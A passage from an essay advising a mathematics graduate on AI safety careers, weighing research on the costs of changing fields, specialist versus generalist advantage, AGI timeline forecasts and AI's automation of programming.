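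The study also found that when researchers publish in a new broad field (the database has 22), their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7, and their chance of writing a hit falls by roughly 40 per cent, similar to the loss in the model. But this doesn't show that the loss lasts. Pivot size depends on the previous three years of work, so people who move and stay soon count as making small pivots again. If a 40 per cent loss lasted three years and then disappeared, the model's 20-year threshold would be 0.58 instead of 0.30.

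Part of the gap also arises because people who often make large pivots evidently write fewer hits whatever they work on. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, the hit rate was 7.5 percentage points lower at a pivot size of 1 than at 0 when comparing papers by different people, but only 4.1 points lower when comparing papers by the same person. Such differences between researchers therefore account for nearly half of the apparent penalty.

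The fall was 3.1 points between papers that the same person had published in the same journal. Those papers reach much the same readers, so an unfamiliar audience probably explains only a small part of this fall. It is more likely that people who have just changed subject know less about their new one.

New researchers face this penalty too. Among researchers who had published equally often in the previous three years, the penalty within a person's own work was 5.0 points for those in their first three years of publishing and 3.1 points for those who had been publishing for at least ten. These estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that beginners move more easily. The penalty also appears in large and small teams, with and without new coauthors, and with and without a grant. Larger teams and new coauthors were associated with higher impact overall, so it still makes sense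 for a person who has to move to find collaborators who know the new subject.

The penalty appears in 93.5 per cent of the fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it has grown over time. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18 per cent of papers, but the three largest are in computing. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the database treats each year's conference as a new journal, so someone who cites the same conference every year can seem to have changed subject. The larger computing fields show the usual penalty, but pivot size is probably still less accurate for machine learning, which includes interpretability, than for chemistry or medicine.

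In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version thought the researchers had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also questioned their use of journals instead of fields to classify references, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain the result. The published study addresses much of this, since the penalty persists when the researchers use fields and when they count citations over two, five or ten years. But the criticism about benefits still applies, because a newcomer may bring a method that other people then use to write hit papers.

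### When outside events force a move

People choose most of their pivots, which makes the penalty hard to interpret. Some leave a subject because their work is going badly, and others because they have seen an opportunity. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, scientists who had built on it have a reason to change subject, even though they did nothing wrong.

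The researchers compared 164,988 people who had cited a paper before its retraction with 162,793 similar people who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

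The effects are small because few people build a career on a paper they have cited once or twice. But the retractions resemble a failed agenda in AI safety more than any of the other evidence does, and they suggest that a forced move may hurt researchers more than the ordinary comparison implies. If the whole fall in hits came from moving, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by about 16 points, twice the difference between people and four times the difference within one person's work.

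That assumption is doubtful, because a retraction can also discredit a topic and ruin half-finished projects, which would hurt people who stay as well as those who leave. A smaller study in the same paper gives some evidence for this. In 2015, psychologists repeated 100 experiments and failed to reproduce 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had relied on those 64 then changed direction only slightly, by 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If moving explained the whole fall, a full pivot would cut the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very uncertain with so few people, but a specialist whose agenda fails is probably harmed by losing the foundations of their work as well as by the move itself.

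COVID-19 drew scientists into a new subject, and by the end of 2020 they had written about 95,500 papers on it. These were too recent to judge by citations, so the researchers judged each by how often its journal had published highly cited papers in the past. COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers that were equally large pivots for their authors, so urgent work had an advantage. But many COVID papers were large pivots, which offset most of that advantage.

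Researchers who already worked on something close to COVID, such as coronaviruses in camels, presumably gained most from switching to it. But how far researchers moved from their earlier work seems to have mattered less consistently than usual. Larger pivots were associated with publication in worse journals in only 59.5 per cent of fields for COVID papers, compared with 89.5 per cent for other papers that year. When a problem is new and urgent, outsiders in some fields may do nearly as well as people with relevant experience.

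### Changing discipline before a doctorate

The graduate has no papers yet, so has little to pivot from. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analyses 171,347 applications from people at about this stage to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of cases, the applicant wanted to leave the discipline of their last degree for another. The paper measures the distance between disciplines by how differently their abstracts use words. A move from physics to astronomy scores 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience 0.64.

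After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, they found that the average change of discipline lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, a relative fall of 5.3 per cent from the overall rate of 15.0 per cent. A grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have had the same effect. Taking part in an undergraduate research programme was associated with an increase of 8.1 percentage points, ten times as much, although the students who get into such programmes may be stronger in other ways.

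A referee from the target field seemed to help. Each unit of distance lowered the chance of admission by 3.5 points without such a referee and by 0.9 points with one. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on both alternative measures. Such a referee may reassure the committee, or may be a sign that the applicant has already worked in the field. Either way, a mathematician who hopes to enter interpretability has a good reason to do a project with someone in the field who can then write a reference.

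Students who had changed discipline graduated more slowly than those who had not, with a graduation rate 10.7 per cent lower at any given time. But they published about as much, and other researchers cited them about as often. They were no more likely to have exceptional success.

People who change subject this early seem mainly to lose time, whereas established scientists who change subject write papers with less impact. Xiang and colleagues warn that something other than changing discipline may have delayed these students. They could follow only applicants who were admitted and enrolled, and people who change discipline may also be less attached to any subject. The results also come from one university.

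### Physicists who gained from moving

One earlier study seems to contradict the pivot penalty. In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) followed 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in American Physical Society journals. They sorted each person's first eight and last eight papers into 67 topics and again used cosine similarity to measure how much the two groups differed. Then they checked whether the later papers were cited more than the earlier ones, relative to the average for their year.

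The physicists who had changed topic the most were also the most likely to have improved, and they had improved by more. This held after the researchers adjusted for some topics attracting more citations than others, so the improvement was not just from moving into popular fields. The physicists who moved also published no more slowly than those who stayed, once the researchers accounted for how many papers each had written.

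The correlation between the size of the change and the share of physicists who improved was 0.78. This overstates the relationship for individual physicists, because the researchers grouped people with similar changes and correlated the groups' averages, which vary much less than individual careers.

The two studies differ in almost every choice they make:

| | Pivot penalty | Physicists |
|---|---|---|
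| What they compare | One paper with the author's previous three years | The last eight papers with the first eight |
| How they identify the subject | Journals in the reference list | Subject codes on the papers |
| Who is included | Researchers in all fields with at least five papers | Physicists with at least 16 papers in one society's journals |
| What counts as success | Top 5 per cent of citations for the field and year | More citations within two years than the author's earlier papers |

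The requirement of 16 papers creates a survivor bias, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It excludes physicists who moved to a new topic, struggled and left research, as well as those who left physics altogether. Physicists whose early papers attracted little attention also had more reason to move than their successful colleagues and more room to improve, a problem that allowing for the popularity of topics does not remove.

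Both results could still be right. Someone who replaces a small part of their work each year makes only small pivots, but may end up far from where they started. Yu and colleagues think most of the large changes in their data happened gradually. The pivot penalty applies to sudden moves, so a career of small steps might avoid most of it. An interpretability researcher could start by using their tools to test models for dangerous abilities, then help design the tests, and later advise officials on what the results mean. But this takes years, and they may not have enough time if the field's priorities reverse suddenly.

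### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Whether to specialise also depends on how quickly a field is moving. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) found that, among mathematicians, fast change favoured specialists, even though generalists might seem to have less to lose when knowledge goes out of date.

Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and stopped them publishing abroad. When the system collapsed, their results suddenly became available. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for 20 years until he asked a Soviet colleague, who said Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Soviet research was much further ahead in some areas, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others, so those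 areas sped up much more, for reasons that had nothing to do with the Western mathematicians working in them.

The researchers followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists were those who had published in only one of 33 areas before the Soviet collapse, and generalists were the 10% whose papers were spread most widely across those areas. The researchers measured output by counting each paper as one plus its later citations.

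Their method, a triple difference, makes three comparisons in turn:

1. They compared each mathematician's output before and after the collapse, which removes lasting differences in talent.
2. They compared the change for specialists with the change for generalists in the same kind of area, which removes anything that affected everyone there.
3. They compared that gap in the faster areas with the gap in the slower ones, which removes any general trend in favour of specialists or generalists.

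The remainder is the effect of the faster pace, provided nothing else affected only specialists in those areas at the same time.

In the slower areas, specialists' output fell by about 22 per cent relative to generalists'. In the faster areas, their relative position was about 83 per cent better than that. The second figure is easy to misread as specialists' lead over generalists, but it starts from the 22 per cent fall. In the faster areas, specialists gained 0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43, or about 43 per cent, on generalists. The study also found that generalists in the faster areas did 37 per cent worse than those in the slower ones. Together these results give the following changes in output, with generalists in slower areas set at 100:

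| | Slower areas | Faster areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

The faster pace raised specialists from 78 to 90 and lowered generalists from 100 to 63, so specialists came out ahead mainly because generalists did worse. Teodoridis and colleagues suggest that generalists could not keep up with new results in several areas at once, and that they also lost out in the competition for attention and collaborators. Generalists in the faster areas had 31 per cent fewer collaborators than those in slower areas, while specialists in the faster areas gained some.

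Three checks support the result. The gap did not start to open before the collapse. When the researchers matched specialists with generalists who had equally good records, the effects were slightly larger. The pattern also appeared in Japan, where nobody has documented any immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition with emigrants for jobs doesn't explain it.

But the Soviet results added to what specialists knew without showing any of it to be wrong. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists might lose their advantage if a discovery overturned the foundations of a field. They describe a 1942 experiment in which people solved five puzzles by the same laborious method and then tried others that had a much simpler solution. None of them noticed the simpler solution, but more than 60 per cent did in another group that the experimenter had warned to be careful.

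An AI safety agenda can go through either kind of change. New models and methods give a specialist more to work with, as the Soviet results did, whereas a finding that the agenda's main method never worked is closer to the revolution. The experiment suggests that specialists could reduce the danger from the second kind with little effort, by regularly reminding themselves to look for a simpler approach. Interpretability researchers might have looked for one earlier when working on sparse autoencoders, which a simpler method eventually beat.

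### Generalists and a cheap sensor

Teodoridis also co-wrote a study in which generalists did better. In 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon connected it to ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, compared researchers of similar ability who had never worked on motion sensing. Those who had published on more varied topics were more successful at combining the new technology with what they already knew.

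*Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021) reports that the more varied researchers were three times as likely to use the technology in their later work. Roboticists used it to help robots navigate difficult ground, and archaeologists used it to let people explore historical sites in three dimensions.

Teodoridis's explanation is that such a tool replaces deep expertise. Someone who wanted to track movement no longer had to know how motion sensing worked. Teodoridis's earlier paper, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that the cheap sensor made teams less dependent on motion-sensing specialists and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part.

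Who does best in a changing field depends on the type of change as well as its speed. Only experts could use the Soviet mathematics, because it built on knowledge they already had. The Kinect made expertise in motion sensing unnecessary, and a tool like that favours people who can think of uses for it. However, the Kinect study compared outsiders only with one another, so it doesn't show that generalists did better work than specialists in motion sensing.

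Both types have appeared in interpretability. The researchers who revived the study of neurons needed detailed knowledge of how networks compute. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language is more like the Kinect, because a biologist or lawyer with a good question about a model could learn something from it.

### The price of a wrong bet and the reward for depth

The evidence on pivots gives the graduate a reason to stay flexible, because specialists who have chosen the wrong agenda lose more if switching sets researchers back. But the evidence on mathematicians favours specialising. If deep expertise is more useful when a field changes fast, people who stay flexible will fall behind in the agenda that turns out to matter.

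A rough calculation weighs the specialist's advantage against the loss from changing direction. Suppose a generalist produces 1 unit a year whatever happens, and a specialist in a fast-moving area produces 1.43, falling to 0.86 if a reversal forces them to move and makes them 40 per cent less productive. Specialising is then better unless the chance of a reversal is above 75 per cent. That threshold drops to 50 per cent if moving makes the specialist 60 per cent less productive, and to 42 per cent if the loss stays at 40 per cent but the specialist's original advantage is only 20 per cent. These figures combine studies that measured different things and ignore the time spent retraining, so they are useful only for seeing the direction of each effect.

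The effects are also likely to occur together. A field that produces new results quickly probably overturns its methods more often, so specialised knowledge may be most valuable where it goes out of date soonest. None of these studies measured both effects in the same field.

The penalty for changing direction is only partly an argument for general skills, because people who move from one subject to another face it with every move. A researcher who spends a year each on interpretability, AI control and agent foundations might face it three times and never stay long enough to recover. The penalty grows with the distance between subjects, which strengthens the case for overlapping specialisms and for a field that already has people working on several agendas.

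### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, not that it made AI safer. A paper on a popular technique can collect hundreds of citations without reducing any risk, and a useful account of why the technique fails may collect very few.

Someone whose agenda has failed might therefore keep the 7.4 per cent hit rate by staying and still do no good, because every hit would be about a method that doesn't work. They might write fewer hits after moving, but those could help. So the pivot penalty is worth considering when choosing a first specialism, but it is a poor reason to stay in one that has stopped being useful.

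AI safety is also very young. Before the collapse, the mathematicians had been publishing for up to ten years in a subject with centuries of results. Some AI safety agendas have existed for only about three years, so newcomers have less to learn and specialists have less to lose, which probably weakens both effects. But a young agenda can depend on older knowledge. Interpretability relies on machine learning, which takes years to learn well, and someone who moved from interpretability to drafting laws would no longer use most of what they had learned.

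In the Soviet study, a mathematician who had divided their papers equally between two areas of pure mathematics counted as a generalist. The equivalent in AI safety would be a researcher who works on both interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities. A person who manages a team at an ordinary company has a different kind of general skill, and none of these studies followed people who left research to learn management and later came back.

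The evidence is therefore of little use for judging the company job, and more useful for deciding how the graduate should use the research post if they take it. Working on one agenda in depth would help them keep up with a fast-moving field. A second, smaller project in a neighbouring agenda, with someone who already works there, would make it easier to change direction if they had to, and that person might later act as a referee.

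## How much time there is to prepare

Two years of management, or a second project in a neighbouring research agenda, will help the mathematics graduate only if there is enough time left to use what they learned. The model of reversals compared careers with 8 and 20 useful years but did not estimate which was more likely. Forecasters disagree widely about how many useful years remain, and anyone who wants to prepare has to use their conflicting forecasts to estimate how much they would lose with each year of delay.

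### The cost of waiting six years

Lawsen, the careers adviser who thought fit should matter more than forecasts when deciding whether to do a doctorate, made such a calculation in 2023. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* uses a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The forecast was a 41 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9 per cent chance that it already existed.

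Lawsen assumed that work done after AGI arrives is worthless. On that assumption, a career that began immediately had a 91 per cent chance of being useful, and one that began six years later had a 41 per cent chance. The delay therefore reduced the career's expected value to 45 per cent (41/91) of what it would have been, so it was worthwhile if it made later work a little more than twice as valuable.

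Lawsen admitted that this method is rough. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the method would show no loss from a six-year delay, although the delay would cut the time for useful work from ten years to four. The method works well if AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, because people who reach the end of the delay before AGI arrives can then expect as many useful years as they could at the start.

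Lawsen also warned against taking the Metaculus figures at face value. He thought nobody could forecast AGI reliably, which was a reason to spread the probability over more years. The forecast is now nearly four years old, and someone who began a six-year doctorate in January 2023 has two years left.

### What people expect in late 2026

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. His figure for 2027 is 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Clark argues that AI research mostly consists of enlarging systems and fixing what breaks, so AI could automate it without having radically new ideas.

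Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By the autumn, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, where it had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is even better suited to rapid progress, because companies mainly want methods that work and can test whether they do.

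In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviews two researchers who disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, one will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent. They differ mainly on how far AI could improve itself with a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

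Some people hold more extreme views. Paul Christiano, formerly of the US AI Safety Institute, thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development (Patel's *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at some engineering within a few years, but doesn't think this will make them dramatically different in nature.

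Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should stop debating whether the time left is short or long. He says informed people disagree so much that everyone should spread their forecast over many years. His own median is 2038, with a 20 per cent chance in the next five years and an 80 per cent interval from three to 100 years.

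Todd plans around three scenarios. In the first, AI can do AI research within a couple of years, as people at the leading companies expect, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress levels off, perhaps for decades.

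Several of these people could be right at once because they are forecasting different events. Clark is forecasting the automation of AI research, while Ord is forecasting "transformative" AI, which would be able to take over the world and would at least double the pace of science and technology. These events could be years apart. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience. He thinks the superintelligence might take between six months and 20 years to become good at senior jobs, depending on the job.

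Ord chose the event of AI becoming able to take over because it is the deadline for making AI safe. One reader of the essay's forum version, *Broad timelines*, objected that people will disagree for years about whether this has happened. Ord replied that using a measurable event, such as AI doing 99 per cent of remote jobs, would require another forecast of how that event relates to the deadline. An earlier event may matter more for the graduate, however, because AI could replace human interpretability researchers before it is able to take over.

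### The same sum with newer forecasts

The graduate's two-year company job would end around the start of 2029, the date discussed in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. By starting useful work then, the graduate would keep about 80 per cent of their expected impact if Erdil is right, but less than half if Kokotajlo is.

The estimates for longer delays need more assumptions. According to Forethought, in March 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks would arrive in the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next and 13 per cent in the one after. The table raises the first figure to 50 per cent, in line with his later view, and keeps the remaining probabilities in the same proportion to one another. For Erdil and Ord, it interpolates linearly between the dates they gave. Erdil's two figures are for slightly different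 events, which the table treats as the same. The number in brackets is how many times more valuable the delay would have to make a person's later work.

| Forecast | Value kept after 2 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% (2.0) | 26% (3.9) | 17% (6.0) |
| Erdil | 80% (1.25) | 70% (1.4) | 59% (1.7) |
| Ord | 90% (1.1) | 73% (1.4) | 56% (1.8) |
| Average of the three | 73% (1.4) | 56% (1.8) | 44% (2.3) |

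On the average forecast, a six-year delay keeps more of a career's value than it did in Lawsen's calculation, despite nearly four years of rapid progress. This is partly because the forecasts are of different events. Lawsen thought that work would still be worth something after AGI as Metaculus defined it, whereas Ord's event is the last moment at which safety work could help. Individual forecasts also differ widely. On Kokotajlo's, a six-year delay loses much more of a career's value than it did on the Metaculus forecast.

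Training that made the graduate 30 per cent more productive, the figure in 80,000 Hours' example, would justify two years away if Erdil or Ord is right. It would fall slightly short of the 36 per cent needed under the average forecast, and far short of what is needed if Kokotajlo is right. The company job would also have to provide this gain on top of whatever the graduate would have learned in the research post.

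### Whether early work is worth more

Lawsen's sum treats every year of work before the deadline as equally valuable. Todd, the reader who also suggested putting 70 per cent of people on the shortest scenario, objected that this understated the reasons for urgency.

Todd's first reason was the growth of the AI safety community, which he thought was probably at least 40 per cent a year and might still be 10 to 20 per cent when the danger arrived. People who join early can recruit and train others, so a year spent building the community would be worth 10 to 20 per cent more if done a year earlier. Todd concluded that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work ten years later. Growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of his range requires some years of faster growth.

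If the graduate planned to build the field, they would lose considerably more by delaying. On the average forecast, two years away would have to make their later work 1.65 to 2 times as valuable to make up for the delay, instead of 1.4 times. Six years away would have to make it 3.2 to 5.3 times as valuable.

Todd's second reason was that some work has to happen in sequence, because each result depends on earlier ones. On such work, one hundred people working for a year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. This applies to the research post more than to most other jobs. The graduate could help find out which interpretability methods fail, and research that builds on those results can't start until someone has produced them.

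The third reason was that people may have more influence if AI comes soon, because fewer others will have prepared. His 70 per cent figure assumed three equally likely scenarios. If output in each scenario grows with the square root of the number of people preparing for it, the figure is right when the same effort achieves about 2.2 times as much in the shortest scenario as in either of the others.

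That ratio is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that an early arrival would be more neglected and more dangerous, but argues that people have overlooked considerations that point the other way. One is how good the future would be if humanity avoided disaster, since safety work achieves more when it protects a better future. Forethought calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in its conclusions.

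Lawsen accepted that Todd's points belonged in a fuller calculation, but replied that he had also left out reasons for delay:

- Work done shortly before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what AGI will be like.
- Experienced researchers may become more valuable as a field grows, because many of the newcomers need direction.
- A doctorate replaces the most junior years of a career instead of moving the whole career later.

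Todd agreed that there were reasons work could become more valuable closer to the event. The second point matters more now than in 2023, because fellowships are bringing in juniors much faster than the field can supervise them. But it is a reason to become experienced soon, and the graduate would gain that experience sooner through the research post.

The third point depends on what the preparation teaches. Suppose a junior researcher produces half as much as an experienced one for the first two years. If a doctorate teaches as much as those two years of work, the student loses one year of an experienced researcher's output and then produces as much as someone who had worked all along. A graduate who went from managing people at a company to interpretability would still be a junior interpretability researcher in 2029, so most of their research career would be delayed by two years. The company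 job would replace junior years only if the graduate meant to go into management or operations, where it teaches the same things.

### Ord's analysis of when labour is worth most

Ord considered the same question nine years before Lawsen, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He begins with near-sightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another danger was more important, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

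A distant problem favours general training, because specialised training depends on guesses about what the problem will be. Ord gives political influence, supporters, money and earning potential as examples of resources that don't depend on such guesses, since people can apply them to whatever the last steps turn out to be. A skilled manager has some of this flexibility but still needs an employer who is doing the right thing.

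Other effects favour earlier work. The first is course-setting, which means noticing that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it. An early correction improves all the work that follows. General training does little to prepare people for course-setting, which requires judging whether a research agenda is worth pursuing. Ord accepted that a field might need some early specialist research just to learn whether a risk was credible and which parts of it to concentrate on.

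Self-improvement is also best done early, because people then have longer to use what they learn. Training in either management or interpretability is worth less when little time is left, but specialised training such as interpretability can also lose its value if priorities reverse.

Work on growing the field is more valuable in the early years than later. Ord thought that until a movement had reached the people who were easiest to recruit, an hour spent building it might produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that growing too quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. General skills such as organising and teaching help the field grow only once people apply them there, so two years of managing people at an ordinary company would not add anyone to AI safety.

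The last effect is serial depth, which Todd later used to argue against Lawsen. Deep research may need a long sequence of steps, each finished before the next can start, like the storeys of a skyscraper. This favours early specialised training, since somebody has to take the first steps. Ord was least sure about this effect. Examples from business suggested that it mattered over a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how it compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

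Ord therefore suggested that the best career advice might change over the decades, from building the movement and setting its course, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He expected to have plenty of time for this. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among the most prominent researchers surveyed it was 2050.

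Ord's current median of 2038 is close to the first of those dates, but 12 of the 24 years between 2014 and 2038 have passed. By his forecast, the field is about halfway through the sequence, where people should be acquiring flexible resources. Kokotajlo's forecast would put it near the end, where they should be doing specialist work.

Events since 2014 partly support Ord's view. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, so technical specialists had to learn a new technology. But many who answered 80,000 Hours' early call to work on AI owe much of their success to joining the field while it was small. When the EA Forum recirculated Ord's essay, an editor asked whether the movement should have invested more in funding, power and general expertise. One reader thought the movement had several times pulled people and resources away from projects that were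 growing well.

### Finding out too late

Lawsen also gave a reason to act as if time were short, though he didn't say how much weight it deserved. People who wrongly expect AI soon still have time to change their plans, while those who wrongly expect it late may find out only when it arrives.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the graduate can produce one unit of useful work a year, or 1.3 units a year after two years of training. Suppose also that AI will make their work useless in either 3 or 20 years, and that they will know which after 3 years.

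| Plan | Output if AI takes 3 years | Output if AI takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Work without ever training | 3 | 20 |
| Train first | 1.3 | 23.4 |
| Work for three years, then train | 3 | 22.5 |

If people who started work could not train later, training first would be better than working as long as the chance of the short scenario was below 67 per cent. Since they can train later, training first is the best plan only if that chance is below 35 per cent. Option value therefore favours starting work at once here, although people usually cite it as an argument for general skills.

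The reader who objected most strongly to Ord's conclusions in *Broad timelines* put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five, and thought most people should concentrate on scenarios in which AI comes soon. The reader argued that work aimed at those scenarios usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a distant date is less useful if AI comes soon.

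The argument is weaker if training is hard to get later. Lawsen pointed out that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so an enrolled student can leave if they learn that time is short. The research post is probably the rarer of the graduate's offers, which strengthens the case for taking it first.

The argument also assumes that the bad news arrives with the AI itself, but some warning may come earlier. Patel changed his mind over three months, partly because of figures from inside the companies. According to Anthropic, Claude was leading more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. A graduate at the company could decide in advance to leave if such figures passed a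 certain level. But they would then enter AI safety as a beginner when there was least time to learn, and Ord doubts that the uncertainty will clear up until events are already happening.

### A student and a senior official

Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential position in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. On the average forecast, ten years of preparation would be worthwhile if it made a student at least 2.3 times as effective, so even a tenfold increase would be more than enough.

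But if work is also worth 10 per cent more for each year earlier it is done, for the reasons Todd gave in 2023, the student would have to become 5.9 times as effective. At 20 per cent a year, the figure would be 14 times. If Kokotajlo is right as well, these figures rise to about 16 and 37. Becoming 100 times as effective would be worthwhile in all four cases, but becoming 10 times as effective would be worthwhile only in the first.

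Todd's figures are also for people who reach an influential position. If only one in five people who try succeed and the rest become no more effective, those who try become about 3 to 21 times as effective on average. Becoming 3 times as effective is only just enough on the average forecast, and too little if early work is also worth more than later work. However, people who work their way up in government can do some good before they reach the top.

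Preparing is worthwhile as long as a person's ability to help grows by a larger percentage each year than the value of using it falls. A student who becomes 10 times as effective over ten years improves by about 26 per cent a year. On the average forecast, the chance that there is still time falls by about 14 per cent a year until 2029 and by about 7 per cent a year for the four years after that. So the student gains by preparing, unless early work is also worth much more than later work. A senior official who already advises ministers might improve by only 5 per cent a year, and so would lose by waiting. The official could also lose influence at any time through a change of government.

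Todd thinks most younger people should plan for AI to arrive somewhat later than in the shortest scenario, while people who are already established can concentrate on the shortest one. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly wants staff at the leading AI companies and in key government posts to focus on very early dates, and people still at school on later ones. As a general rule, Delaney suggests planning for the date by which AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. That date would be late 2029 on the average forecast, less than a year after the company job ended, but 2033 on Ord's.

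Ord likewise wants different people to specialise in different timescales. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but would still be the better choice if it had 10 times the impact of the alternatives. His examples include rising to senior positions in government and starting organisations. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and over 10,000 people have since joined.

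A two-year management job is unlikely to bring an increase on that scale by itself. Ord's argument therefore supports spending years working towards a position of influence or research leadership more than it supports general training. The research post could be the first step towards leading research, and it would produce useful results even if AI arrived before the graduate advanced further. If the graduate's forecast is close to Kokotajlo's, the company job would have to double the value of their later work to be worth taking, so they should take the research post. If it is close to Ord's, spending two years at the company would lose only about a tenth of that value, and the chance of a reversal and the difficulty of switching matter more than the date AI arrives.

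## Which general skills keep their value as AI takes over research work

A skill that every AI safety organisation needs today would protect the mathematics graduate if one research agenda failed, because the other agendas would still need it. But it would not protect the graduate against automation, which lowers a skill's value everywhere at once. The graduate could learn such a skill at the company and find three years later that AI does it for all of these organisations.

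The two dangers may also arrive together. Suppose the graduate learns to program so that she has other work, worth 5, if interpretability fails, which has a 40 per cent chance of happening. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over programming by then, whether or not interpretability fails, the backup adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1 on average. But rapid progress in AI could both overturn research methods and automate programming. If AI takes over programming in 90 per cent of the cases where interpretability fails, the backup adds only 0.4 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.2, even if the overall chance of automation is still 50 per cent.

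### What happened to programming

Programming once looked like one of the safest general skills. Karnofsky's 2021 essay included software engineering among the aptitudes worth building. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) recalls that 80,000 Hours had told people to learn to code about ten years earlier, just before demand grew rapidly.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. One employee reported writing no code for about five months. Someone who learned to program in 2021 therefore had roughly four years before AI began to take over coding at a leading company.

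Engineers there still choose the goals, direct Claude and review what it produces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement: people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. AI agents do very little of the high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

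The work left to engineers is shrinking, however. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. AI has also begun to review code, and Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that in 86 of 100 test tasks, the model improved working scientific software more than experts had.

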